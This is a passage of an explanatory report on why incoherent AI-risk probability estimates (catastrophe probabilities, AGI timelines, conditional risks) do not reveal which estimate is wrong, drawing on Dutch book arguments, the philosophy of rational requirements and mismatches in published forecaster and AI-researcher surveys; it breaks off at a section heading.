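# Why incoherence among AI risk credences does not reveal which credence is wrong

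## Credences, coherence and the example used throughout

Forecasts of the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are usually probabilities. Researchers, professional forecasters and public figures estimate how likely it is that AI will match human abilities, that its developers will manage to control it, and that it will cause a catastrophe. These probabilities depend on one another, so one person's estimates can together violate the laws of probability. When that happens, at least one estimate has to change. Finding out which one is a separate problem, and philosophers, statisticians and critics of AI forecasts have approached it in quite different ways.

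A credence is the strength of a person's belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) uses the roll of a die to illustrate how credences can go wrong. Someone who believes more strongly that the die will land on six than that it will land on an even number has made a mistake, which we can see without rolling the die because six is an even number. Similarly, an AI catastrophe before 2050 is also an AI catastrophe before 2100, so a forecaster's credence in the first should not exceed their credence in the second.

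### The rules of probability

Probabilism is the view that a person's credences ought to obey the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three. First, no credence may fall below 0. Second, a logical truth gets credence 1. An example is "Either someone builds artificial general intelligence by 2100 or nobody does" (artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work). Third, when two propositions exclude each other, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences. A forecaster who gives 0.40 to AGI arriving by 2050 and 0.40 to AGI arriving between 2051 and 2100 must therefore give 0.80 to AGI by 2100. The axioms also imply that the credences in a proposition and its denial add up to 1, so this forecaster must give 0.20 to no AGI by 2100.

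A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition of another:

P(catastrophe | AGI) = P(AGI and catastrophe) / P(AGI)

The vertical bar means "given", and the formula applies whenever P(AGI) is above 0. For example, if eighty of a hundred equally likely futures contain AGI, and catastrophe occurs in twenty of those eighty, the probability of catastrophe given AGI is 20/80, or 0.25. The calculation leaves out the twenty futures without AGI.

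Multiplying both sides by P(AGI) gives the product rule: the probability that two things both happen is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the one. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80 per cent. The institute also asked in what year this would happen, supposing that it happens before 2100, and the median answer was 2050. Someone who adopted both medians would therefore give agreement by 2050 a probability of 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, rather than the 0.50 that "median year 2050" suggests on its own.

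The rule of total probability splits an event into cases and adds up their probabilities. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster thinks that, given AGI, alignment (the task of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them) fails with probability 0.40. The forecaster also thinks that catastrophe has probability 0.55 if alignment fails and 0.05 if it succeeds. The probability of catastrophe given AGI is then 0.40 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.22 + 0.03 = 0.25.

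A set of credences is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them, and incoherent otherwise. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) use essentially this definition for forecasts in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. In one of their examples, a forecaster gives 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to another, although the second event happens whenever the first does. Either number could be part of a sensible forecast, but no single distribution could produce both.

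### P(doom), timelines and the odds of alignment

The best-known number in discussions of AI risk is a person's credence in an AI catastrophe. Its half-joking name, p(doom), spread in 2023, but this report uses "catastrophe probability" and always attaches a date. People's timelines are their credences about when AGI will arrive, and a timeline probability is the credence that it arrives by a stated date. The odds that alignment succeeds affect the conditional catastrophe probability, which is the credence in catastrophe given that AGI arrives, as in the calculation that ended in 0.25.

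People use the term "p(doom)" for several of these quantities. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, found it used for the probability that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, for the same probability over 80 to 200 years, and for the probability that humanity dies soon after AGI or superintelligence, given that it arrives. A forecaster who answers 25 per cent when asked to assume that AGI arrives, and 20 per cent when not asked to assume this, may hold the same opinion both times.

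The date a p(doom) refers to matters as much as the conditions attached to it. A reader of *Stop talking about p(doom)* on the Effective Altruism Forum described people who expect today's language models to fall short of AGI but think AGI will be hard to align when it arrives. Such a person can have a high p(doom) for 2100 and a low one for 2030 without contradiction.

People's figures for p(doom) can also differ because they mean different things by doom. One commenter on King's essay invented an exchange in which Alice puts p(doom) at 90 per cent and Bob puts it at 5 per cent. Alice means humanity losing control of its future, while Bob means extinction. Bob would put the loss of control at 95 per cent, so the two nearly agree about that outcome even though their stated figures are 85 points apart.

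Definitions of AGI cause similar confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the widely used definition from the forecasting site Metaculus as both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, so a system could do remote office work and still fail the test, but it leaves out the ability to pursue long projects or reach new scientific insights.

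A definition can change an answer greatly, as the survey of 2,778 AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) shows. The combined forecast gave unaided machines a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the forecast reached 50 per cent only in 2116. Grace and colleagues did not know what accounted for the gap. The two milestones look nearly the same, but only the first question told researchers to assume that science continues without major disruption, and those who got the second had just been thinking about surgeons and truck drivers.

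Coherence concerns the credences that one person holds at one time, so a difference between two groups' credences is not incoherence. Grace and colleagues obtained a median of 5 per cent for a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University adapted that question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60 per cent band before the event began. Its explanations for the gap include a self-selected audience, the added word "unimpeded" in the question, answers in bands instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

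### The three-outcome example

The rest of this discussion uses an invented forecaster who avoids all these confusions. Her answers all share one definition of AGI, one definition of AI catastrophe and one date, 2100. Her credence in AGI by 2100 is 0.80, and her credence in AI catastrophe by 2100 if AGI arrives by then is 0.25. When asked directly for her credence in AI catastrophe by 2100, she says 0.05. The example also assumes that AI catastrophe requires AGI.

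By the rule of total probability, her timeline and her conditional credence imply

P(catastrophe) = 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.20

Her direct estimate, a probability for the event as a whole, is 0.05. Her decomposed estimate, which she gets by working through the steps that lead to the event, is 0.20, four times as high.

We can also describe this clash in terms of outcomes. If catastrophe requires AGI, exactly one of the outcomes in this table must occur.

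| Outcome by 2100 | Her credence | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 0.20 | 1 − 0.80 |
| AGI without catastrophe | 0.60 | 0.80 × (1 − 0.25) |
| AI catastrophe | 0.05 | direct estimate |
| Sum | 0.85 | should be 1 |

Exactly one of the outcomes must occur, so coherent credences in them would add up to 1. Hers fall short by 0.15, the difference between 0.20 and 0.05. Any two of her original answers are coherent together, but all three are not.

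The assumption about AGI simplifies the calculation, but the clash does not depend on it. If weaker AI could also cause a catastrophe, the zero in the calculation would become a positive number and the decomposed estimate would rise above 0.20, further from 0.05. The clash does depend on the dates matching. If her 0.05 were for catastrophe by 2050 and her other answers were for 2100, they would not conflict, because most of the danger could lie in the second half of the century.

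### Inaccurate, unsupported, incoherent

Someone who calls the forecaster's 0.05 "wrong" could be making any of three complaints, and people often slide from one to another.

The complaint may be that the credence is inaccurate, meaning far from the truth. A scoring rule measures how far. Under the quadratic rule, which the statistician Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, the penalty for a credence is its squared distance from 1 if the event happens and from 0 if it does not. If 2100 comes without an AI catastrophe, the penalty is 0.0025 for the direct estimate of 0.05 and 0.04 for the decomposed estimate of 0.20, so the direct estimate is more accurate. If a catastrophe happens, the penalties are 0.9025 and 0.64, so the decomposed estimate is more accurate, but nobody can know in advance which outcome will occur.

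The complaint may instead be that the evidence does not support the credence. King reports that opponents of AI safety arguments commonly dismiss p(doom) as a made-up number with no grounding in reality, which is this kind of complaint. Support depends on what people know now, so someone who gives 0.9 to AGI by 2030 because of a dream has an unsupported credence even if AGI arrives in 2029. For some events, one can check support against frequencies. For example, a credence of 0.2 fits the record if a fifth of similar propositions have turned out true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the philosophers who favour this test do not claim to explain which propositions count as similar. That gap matters little for a forecast of rain tomorrow, but an AI catastrophe has no agreed class of precedents, so deciding what counts as similar is most of the problem.

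Incoherence is a matter of how credences fit together, and anyone can check for it with pencil and paper. It does not follow from either of the other faults. The dreamer who gives 0.9 to AGI by 2030 and 0.1 to no AGI by then is coherent. A person can also be incoherent without neglecting evidence. The encyclopedia's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a person who knows that some sentence is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but has no idea which. A credence of 0.5 seems the fair response to her ignorance, but it violates the probability axioms, which require a credence of 1 or 0.

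The forecaster's sum of 0.85 therefore convicts her of incoherence and of nothing else. Her 0.05 may be the best-supported number of the lot.

### The argument from sure loss

The classic argument that a clash between credences is a defect, even when nobody can fault any of the numbers on its own, comes from betting. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned it in passing in "Truth and Probability" (1926), and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, whose term "incoherent" is still used, developed it in 1937.

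The argument treats a credence as a fair price for a bet. Someone with credence 0.60 in a proposition should be equally willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true. Suppose a bookmaker buys one ticket from the forecaster on each outcome in the table, paying her 20, 60 and 5 cents, or 85 cents in all. Exactly one of the outcomes will occur, so she will owe him $1 and lose 15 cents whichever it is. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Prices that break the axioms always allow one, and John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that prices that obey the axioms never do, at least within a suitably limited class of bets.

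This is a weak warning about money. The forecaster can decline to bet, or she might meet a foolish bookmaker who sells her the three tickets for 85 cents, giving her a sure gain of 15 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek turned this possibility into a mock "Czech Book" argument *for* incoherence. Accepting each bet on its own also may not commit someone to accepting them all together. A man with four dollars who needs two for the bus may gladly accept either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both.

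Many defenders of the argument, following a passage in Ramsey, therefore treat the bookmaker as an illustration and place the fault in the forecaster's valuations. The three tickets together are worth exactly $1 whatever happens, but she values them at a total of 85 cents when they are offered separately. Her choices would depend on how the options were presented, which Ramsey thought absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts a limited version of this view. It attributes the fault to credences together with the way a person uses them to value bets, and says it is doubtful that reason requires anyone to find every hidden inconsistency. Predd and colleagues defend coherence without relying on bets, by proving that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty however events turn out.

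The bookmaker needs no knowledge of AI to collect his 15 cents, only the forecaster's prices. Each ticket is fairly priced by her own credences, and she loses money only on the tickets taken together. He would make the same 15 cents whether her mistake was in the timeline, the conditional credence or the direct estimate, so his profit does not reveal which one is wrong.

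## One broken constraint and the many ways to repair it

One equation connects the forecaster's three answers:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe | AGI)

Her direct estimate makes the left side of the equation 0.05, but her other two answers make the right side 0.20. She can restore coherence by keeping any two of the three numbers and solving for the third. The table shows the credences that result from each choice.

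| The one answer she changes | No AGI | AGI without catastrophe | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, from 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Catastrophe given AGI, from 0.25 to 0.0625 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| AGI by 2100, from 0.80 to 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

If she raises her direct estimate, she thinks there is a one-in-five chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If she lowers her conditional credence, she still expects AGI but thinks there is a fifteen-in-sixteen chance that no catastrophe would follow. If she lowers her timeline probability, she thinks AGI will probably not arrive this century but still considers it as dangerous as before.

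She can also spread the change over several answers. Credences of 0.60 in AGI, 0.20 in catastrophe given AGI and 0.12 in catastrophe are coherent, because 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. In general, she can choose any credence in AGI above 0 and any credence in catastrophe that is no larger, then divide the second by the first to get the conditional credence. There are infinitely many such combinations, some of them far from her original answers. Raising all three numbers, to 0.90, 0.40 and 0.36, would make her just as coherent.

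The test for coherence uses only the numbers, and no calculation with them can show what grounds a person has for each one. Suppose Ana and Ben both give the forecaster's three answers. Ana has spent years studying AI progress and alignment, but she made up the 0.05 on the spot when a journalist asked. Ben based his 0.05 on a long study of predicted technological disasters and copied the other two figures from a website. Although their credences are incoherent in the same way, Ana should probably raise her 0.05, while Ben should probably reconsider the figures he copied.

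### The shape of the coherent region

The simplest case involves two credences, which we can plot on a flat graph. *Accuracy and the Credence-Belief Connection* (Pettigrew 2015) describes an agent, Cleo, who has credence 0.7 in a proposition and 0.6 in its denial. If we plot the first credence on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, the coherent pairs form a line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Cleo's point, (0.7, 0.6), lies above that line. She can become coherent by moving straight down to (0.7, 0.3), straight left to (0.4, 0.6), or diagonally to (0.55, 0.45), the coherent pair that Pettigrew marks on his graph.

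The forecaster's credences in the three outcomes can be plotted as a point in three dimensions, one for each outcome. The coherent credences form a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), where each corner represents certainty in one outcome. Her credences, (0.20, 0.60, 0.05), add up to only 0.85, so they lie off the triangle, on the same side as the origin.

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, describe the region for any finite list of events. Each way the world could turn out makes some events on the list true (1) and the others false (0), and the coherent credences are exactly the weighted averages of these patterns. Their example uses the events "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy". There are four possible patterns, so the region is a tetrahedron, a solid with four corners and four flat faces. Each face marks the limit of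 one rule, such as

P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) ≤ 1

Someone who gives these events credences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 breaks the rule, because the left side comes to 1.2, which is above the limit of 1. She could fix this by raising the last credence to 0.5, lowering the first to 0.6 or lowering the second to 0.5. The rule sets only an upper limit, so she could also make a larger change, such as lowering the first to 0.55.

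Regions of this kind are convex, so a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A forecaster undecided between two repairs can therefore average them. For example, averaging the repair that raises the direct estimate with the one that lowers the conditional credence gives the three outcomes credences of 0.20, 0.675 and 0.125, which add up to 1.

Averaging repairs works for credences in outcomes but can fail for conditional credences, which are ratios. For example, one repair lowers the conditional credence, giving 0.80 to AGI and 0.0625 to catastrophe given AGI. Another lowers the timeline probability, giving 0.20 and 0.25. Both leave catastrophe at 0.05. Averaging these credences gives 0.50 for AGI, 0.156 for catastrophe given AGI and 0.05 for catastrophe, which is incoherent because 0.50 × 0.156 is about 0.078, not 0.05. Averaging the outcome probabilities and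 then recalculating the conditional credence avoids this. The averages are 0.50 for no AGI, 0.45 for AGI without catastrophe and 0.05 for AGI with catastrophe, so the conditional credence is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10.

Hess and Levine also prove that, under mild conditions, an incoherent set of credences has exactly one closest coherent set on a given measure of distance, but someone still has to choose the measure.

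### Logical relations and changes of mind

The product rule is not an instruction to multiply 0.80 by 0.25 and believe the result. The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) argued against reading logic in this way. He pointed out that modus ponens, the principle that "p" and "if p then q" together imply "q", has no exceptions, but the matching rule of inference, that anyone who believes the premises should come to believe the conclusion, does, because sometimes the right response is to abandon a premise. For example, someone who believes that the library opens every Monday and that today is Monday should stop believing that it is open if she finds the door locked. Harman also worried about clutter, since a person who drew every conclusion that followed from her beliefs would fill her mind with trivia.

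Harman's *Change in View* (1986) builds a theory on the distinction between principles of reasoning, which are for revising beliefs and intentions, and principles of logic. Harman connects the two cautiously, holding that if a person's beliefs immediately imply a proposition, that *can* be a reason to believe it. Similarly, the forecaster's credences of 0.80 and 0.25 can give her a reason to move to 0.20, but her doubts about 0.20 can equally give her a reason to reconsider the 0.80 or the 0.25.

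The philosopher John Broome put a related idea in terms of what rationality requires. Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* illustrates the issue with someone at a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes that she must stand in line to do so, but does not intend to stand in line. Something has gone wrong, but it may not follow that she ought to stand in line, because perhaps she ought not to be at the fair at all. She could instead put things right by giving up her intention to ride.

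On a narrow-scope reading, a person who has the first two attitudes must also have the third, so the woman at the fair must intend to stand in line. On Broome's wide-scope reading, the requirement prohibits the combination of intending to ride, believing that standing in line is necessary, and not intending to stand in line. Way explains in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements* that the case for the wide reading rests on examples in which one of the first attitudes is irrational. If someone believes p out of wishful thinking, it is implausible that rationality requires her to believe whatever p implies.

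On the narrow reading, if the forecaster's credences are 0.80 in AGI and 0.25 in catastrophe given AGI, she must give catastrophe 0.20. On the wide reading, she must not hold those two credences together with a credence in catastrophe other than 0.20.

The narrow reading has a further difficulty, because the product rule can be solved for any of its terms. From her credences of 0.05 in catastrophe and 0.25 in catastrophe given AGI, we could derive a requirement to give AGI 0.20. From 0.05 in catastrophe and 0.80 in AGI, we could derive a requirement to give catastrophe given AGI 0.0625. If the forecaster obeyed all three requirements, she would give 0.20 to catastrophe, 0.20 to AGI and 0.0625 to catastrophe given AGI. But 0.20 × 0.0625 is 0.0125, so she would be incoherent again. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that only one of the requirements is genuine, or that the other two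 lapse once she has obeyed one, but would still need a reason for choosing that one, which the product rule does not provide.

### Do conflicts between credences have a direction?

The philosophers Mark Schroeder and Niko Kolodny object that the wide reading treats all ways out of a conflict alike, although some are better than others. Their main example is a person who believes she ought to do something but does not intend to do it. She could end the conflict by forming the intention or by dropping the belief. Schroeder points out that dropping the belief because she is not going to act on it is rationalisation, which is a vice, whereas acting on the belief is following her conscience.

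Kolodny's test is that a requirement to give up one of two conflicting attitudes is genuine only if a person can reason from each attitude to dropping the other. Reasoning has to start from an attitude, not from the lack of one, so the person in the example can reason from her belief to an intention but not from having no intention to dropping the belief. Kolodny concludes that there is no wide-scope requirement in such cases. Way rejects this test because a person who fails to form the intention may still know that she ought to act and have no rational way of giving up that knowledge.

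Kolodny's test causes no trouble for the forecaster, however that dispute is settled. She holds all three credences, so she can reason from any two of them to giving up the third, for example from 0.80 and 0.25 to giving up 0.05. Kolodny says that someone with two inconsistent beliefs could rationally revise either or both in light of the evidence against them. If she had never formed an opinion about catastrophe as a whole, she could reason in only one direction, towards 0.20, but her two credences would then fit together and need no repair.

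Kolodny also doubts that people have any reason to be coherent for its own sake. Way quotes him as finding it "outlandish" to rank such "psychic tidiness" with pleasure, friendship and knowledge. This doubt is weaker for credences than for intentions, because incoherence also makes forecasters less accurate than they could be, as Predd and colleagues proved.

Schroeder's objection partly carries over. Suppose the forecaster lowers her credence in AGI from 0.80 to 0.20 because she has already told a newspaper that the risk is 5 per cent and does not want to retract it. Her credences are now coherent, but she has changed her mind for a bad reason. Way's reply to Schroeder covers this case. He argues that complying with a wide-scope requirement is not enough for rationality, because people must also form and revise their attitudes on suitable grounds. On one account he discusses, a belief is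 a suitable ground for dropping an attitude only if what is believed would, if true, be a reason against that attitude. What the forecaster told the newspaper is not evidence about when AGI will arrive, so on this account it is not a suitable ground for lowering her credence.

However, rationalisation does not always favour the same number. The forecaster would do no better to raise her direct estimate to 0.20 to get more attention, and she might have excellent evidence for lowering her timeline probability. So there can be a right way to revise her estimates, but it depends on her evidence, not on a number's position in the equation.

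It is sometimes easy to tell which credence to revise. Suppose she never judged the risk of catastrophe as a whole and got her 0.05 by multiplying 0.25 by 0.20, mistakenly using her credence in *no* AGI instead of the 0.80 she gives to AGI. The 0.05 then rests only on that mistake, and she should replace it with 0.20.

Schroeder also worries that adding principles to the wide reading may turn it back into the narrow one. If an independent principle forbids a person to drop the belief that she ought to act, her only option is to form the intention. Way replies that his principles avoid this result because they rule out only bad grounds for dropping the belief. He also accepts that a narrow requirement may apply when the attitudes it starts from are rational and the person cannot rationally drop them. For the forecaster, if the evidence firmly supports both 0.80 and 0.25, she must move to 0.20,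 but this conclusion depends on that evidence as well as the product rule.

### When incoherence narrows the blame

Some violations of the axioms involve just one credence. Anyone who gives 0.95 to a logical truth should change that credence, whatever else they believe. Broome allows a similar exception to his wide-scope view for the requirement not to believe a contradictory proposition. Even then, someone who gives a sentence 0.5 because she cannot tell whether it is logically true or logically false may need a proof to know whether to move to 1 or to 0.

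A credence below 0 or above 1 is also faulty in itself if the forecaster states it, but not if it is calculated from other credences she states. Suppose she gave 0.05 to AGI and 0.20 to catastrophe, while still assuming that catastrophe requires AGI. Her credence in catastrophe given AGI would be 0.20/0.05 = 4, which is impossible, but either stated number could be wrong.

The limits of 0 and 1 can also rule out a repair without showing which credence is wrong. If the forecaster had given catastrophe 0.50 instead of 0.05 and kept her conditional credence of 0.25, she could not repair the set by changing only her credence in AGI, because it would have to be 2. That credence might still be mistaken, but at least one of the others would have to be mistaken too.

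People may also blame a number because it is involved in several mismatches. Suppose the forecaster believes that an AI catastrophe can happen in only two ways: AI systems escape human control, or people use AI for deliberate destruction. She defines the two so that they can't both happen, and gives them credences of 0.12 and 0.08. These add up to 0.20, the same figure she gets from her timeline and conditional credence. Her 0.05 now conflicts with two calculations, and changing it to 0.20 would remove both conflicts.

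To keep the 0.05, she must lower at least three other numbers. She has to lower either her credence in AGI or her credence in catastrophe given AGI, and she has to lower both routes, since 0.12 and 0.08 are each more than 0.05. She could, for instance, cut her credence in catastrophe given AGI to 0.0625 and the routes to 0.03 and 0.02.

Preferring one change to three is reasonable if mistakes are rare and independent. Suppose each of her five numbers independently has a one-in-ten chance of resting on a mistake. The chance that the 0.05 is the only mistake is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.066. The chance that the conditional credence and the two routes are the only mistakes is 0.1³ × 0.9², or about 0.0008, 81 times smaller.

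But the independence assumption may well be false. She may have found her figures for the two routes by dividing up the 0.20 she had already calculated, in which case the second calculation only repeats the first. Or she may have based all four numbers on the assumption that AI will soon improve itself with little human help. If that assumption has a one-in-ten chance of being mistaken, and so does whatever lies behind her 0.05, the two explanations are equally likely. So the rule of changing as few numbers as possible, which philosophers have developed into formal theories of belief revision, does not follow from the laws of probability.

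The number of changes each repair requires also depends on which questions she has answered. Suppose she divides her 0.05 into 0.02 for a catastrophe by 2060 and 0.03 for a later one, and then divides the 0.05 again by whether a company or a government built the system. Moving to 0.20 now requires changing three numbers, the 0.05 itself and one from each division. Keeping the 0.05 also requires three changes. With a third division, keeping it would require fewer changes than moving to 0.20, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

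Hess and Levine deal with a similar problem when they merge forecasts from several experts. A meteorologist who gives a 40 per cent chance of rain and a 70 per cent chance of clouds has already implied a 30 per cent chance of sun, so the merged forecast should not change if she also states it. They call this property content invariance, and note that adding up the distances for each stated credence does not guarantee it.

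Even in the original example, which repair makes the fewest changes depends on whether we count the forecaster's answers or the outcomes in the table. Lowering her credence in AGI to 0.20 changes one of her three answers but changes the credences in two of the three outcomes. Raising her credence in no AGI from 0.20 to 0.35 changes the credence in only one outcome but changes two of her answers, which become 0.65 for AGI and about 0.077 for catastrophe given AGI.

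## Mismatches in published AI risk forecasts

The invented forecaster gave all three answers herself, using one date and one set of definitions. Published forecasts are rarely this uniform. Several organisations have asked people for both a timeline probability and a catastrophe probability, or for the same quantity in two ways, and the answers often conflict. Some of these conflicts disappear once we account for differences in dates and definitions. Others remain, but the published figures are mostly medians or averages, which can conflict even if every member of the group is coherent.

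### Superforecasters and a six-step argument

The best-documented case began with a report by Joe Carlsmith, a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked whether power-seeking AI poses an existential risk, roughly a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He split this risk into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, and multiplied his credences in them to get about 5 per cent by 2070. Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. They were to make their own forecasts for Carlsmith's premises and answer separate questions about AGI.

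Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, first answered the questions independently in September 2022. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge one another, and others added their judgements. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

| Premise, by 2070 and given the premises above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Superforecasters' running product |
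|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | 42% |
| Some deployed systems seek power with high impact, such as $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 10% |
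| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2 per cent, but their median for the probability that all six are true was 1 per cent, about five times higher. Good Judgment had also asked them whether multiplying gave them a different number from a direct estimate, because of a worry that long chains of premises push estimates down, known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

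If one person held these seven numbers, the limits of 0 and 1 would rule out some ways of making them consistent. She could lower the 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. If she kept the 1 per cent and changed only one premise, she would have to raise the fifth from 5 to about 24 per cent, because changing any other premise alone would require a probability above 1. For example, even if she were certain that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, the product would reach only about 0.5 per cent.

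On the separate questions, the superforecasters gave AGI a 12 per cent chance of existing by 2043, 40 per cent by 2070 and 60 per cent by 2100. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6 per cent chance that humanity would go extinct or have its future potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because of a loss of control of AGI. Multiplying 0.40 by 0.06 gives another figure, 2.4 per cent.

So the same project yielded 0.2, 1 and 2.4 per cent for what sounds like a single risk. The 1 and 2.4 per cent are consistent because their dates and definitions differ. The 2.4 per cent includes catastrophes up to 2200, while the six premises only cover the period to 2070. It also includes any loss of control of AGI, even one that does not follow Carlsmith's steps. Carlsmith thought such scenarios might add a percentage point or two to his own 5 per cent. But the 1 per cent could include catastrophes caused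 by systems that fall short of AGI, so either figure could be the higher one without contradiction.

Differences in definition can also reconcile the 80 per cent in the first premise with the 40 per cent for AGI by 2070. The premise requires only that advanced planning systems be feasible to build, whereas the separate question requires AGI to exist. Someone who holds both numbers must give at least 40 per cent to futures in which such systems are feasible by 2070 but AGI does not exist by then. That is coherent, though Carlsmith left open whether the definitions differ enough to justify so large a gap.

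The 0.2 and 1 per cent figures are for the same six premises, with the same definitions and date, so differences in what was being forecast do not explain the gap between them.

### Two descriptions of full automation

AI researchers have also given clashing answers about timelines. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the dates by which respondents gave machines a 50 per cent chance of doing every task and of doing every occupation were 69 years apart.

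Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent, so these dates are not medians of people's answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, so the exact dates depend partly on the method.

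However, the gap is too large and has lasted too long to be a quirk of one year's curves. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the results of the fourth survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Survey | Every task, 50% date | Every occupation, 50% date | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
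| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap has nearly halved since 2022, but the occupations date is still more than half a century later than the tasks date. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the occupations date should be no later. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expect humanity to develop AI that does everything better than people and then "effectively sit on that for several generations".

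Both survey questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". The survey's definitions therefore do not support a reading by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) that would remove the oddity. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, they say that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, and that deployment could take decades.

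A better explanation for the mismatch is that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Suppose a researcher is certain that, without a disruption, machines will be able to do every task by 2116, but gives only a 50 per cent chance that every occupation will be automated by then. To be consistent, she must put the chance of a disruption at 50 per cent or more. If she is only 75 per cent sure about the tasks, she must put it at a third or more. Someone could hold such views, but they are far more pessimistic about science than the question's wording would suggest.

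Grace and colleagues estimated the date a third way, by asking researchers how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it, and extrapolating. The median was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the question about tasks and far from the 93 years from the question about occupations. But human-level performance in one research area is a much narrower achievement than the automation of every job. A researcher could reasonably expect it decades earlier, so the gap doesn't show that the occupations answer is mistaken.

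The survey contains another mismatch, which differences in definition cannot explain. Grace and colleagues gave some participants a probability and asked for the year, and gave the others a year and asked for the probability. For the tasks milestone, the forecast from those who supplied years reached 50 per cent in 17 years, and the forecast from those who supplied probabilities reached it in 34. Both groups were asked about the same milestone, so a coherent person who answered consistently would give the same curve either way.

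### Broad and narrow questions about extinction

AI Impacts also varied its questions about extinction. The broad question, about AI causing human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power, had a median answer of 5 per cent in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 16.2 per cent for the question's 1,321 answers, which is higher than the median because a minority gave high figures. AI Impacts found medians of 5 per cent or more on all four of its questions about such outcomes.

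Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. If 51 per cent gave at least 10 per cent, the median was at least 10 per cent, so one version had at least twice the median of the broad question. That version was reportedly the narrower one, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Any such catastrophe is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances, so the narrower question should have received the lower answers.

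The difference is smaller than a doubling suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and few choose a figure between 5 and 10 per cent. If 2 per cent of the researchers had answered 5 per cent instead of 10, the share at 10 or above would have fallen from 51 to 49 per cent, and the median would have dropped too.

The broad question's median had risen to 10 per cent by the 2024 survey. Portfolio gives that question's mean as 18.3 per cent and the mean for three versions of the question combined, with 1,489 answers, as 18.2 per cent. Together, the other two versions must therefore have averaged about the same as the broad one. The narrower question could still have drawn higher answers than the broad one if the third version drew lower ones.

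These surveys reach only some AI researchers. The 2024 survey sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got responses from about 10 per cent. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The low response rate affects how well the figures represent the field, but it matters less for the mismatch between answers to two wordings of a question, provided that similar people answered each.

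### Linked questions from the Forecasting Research Institute

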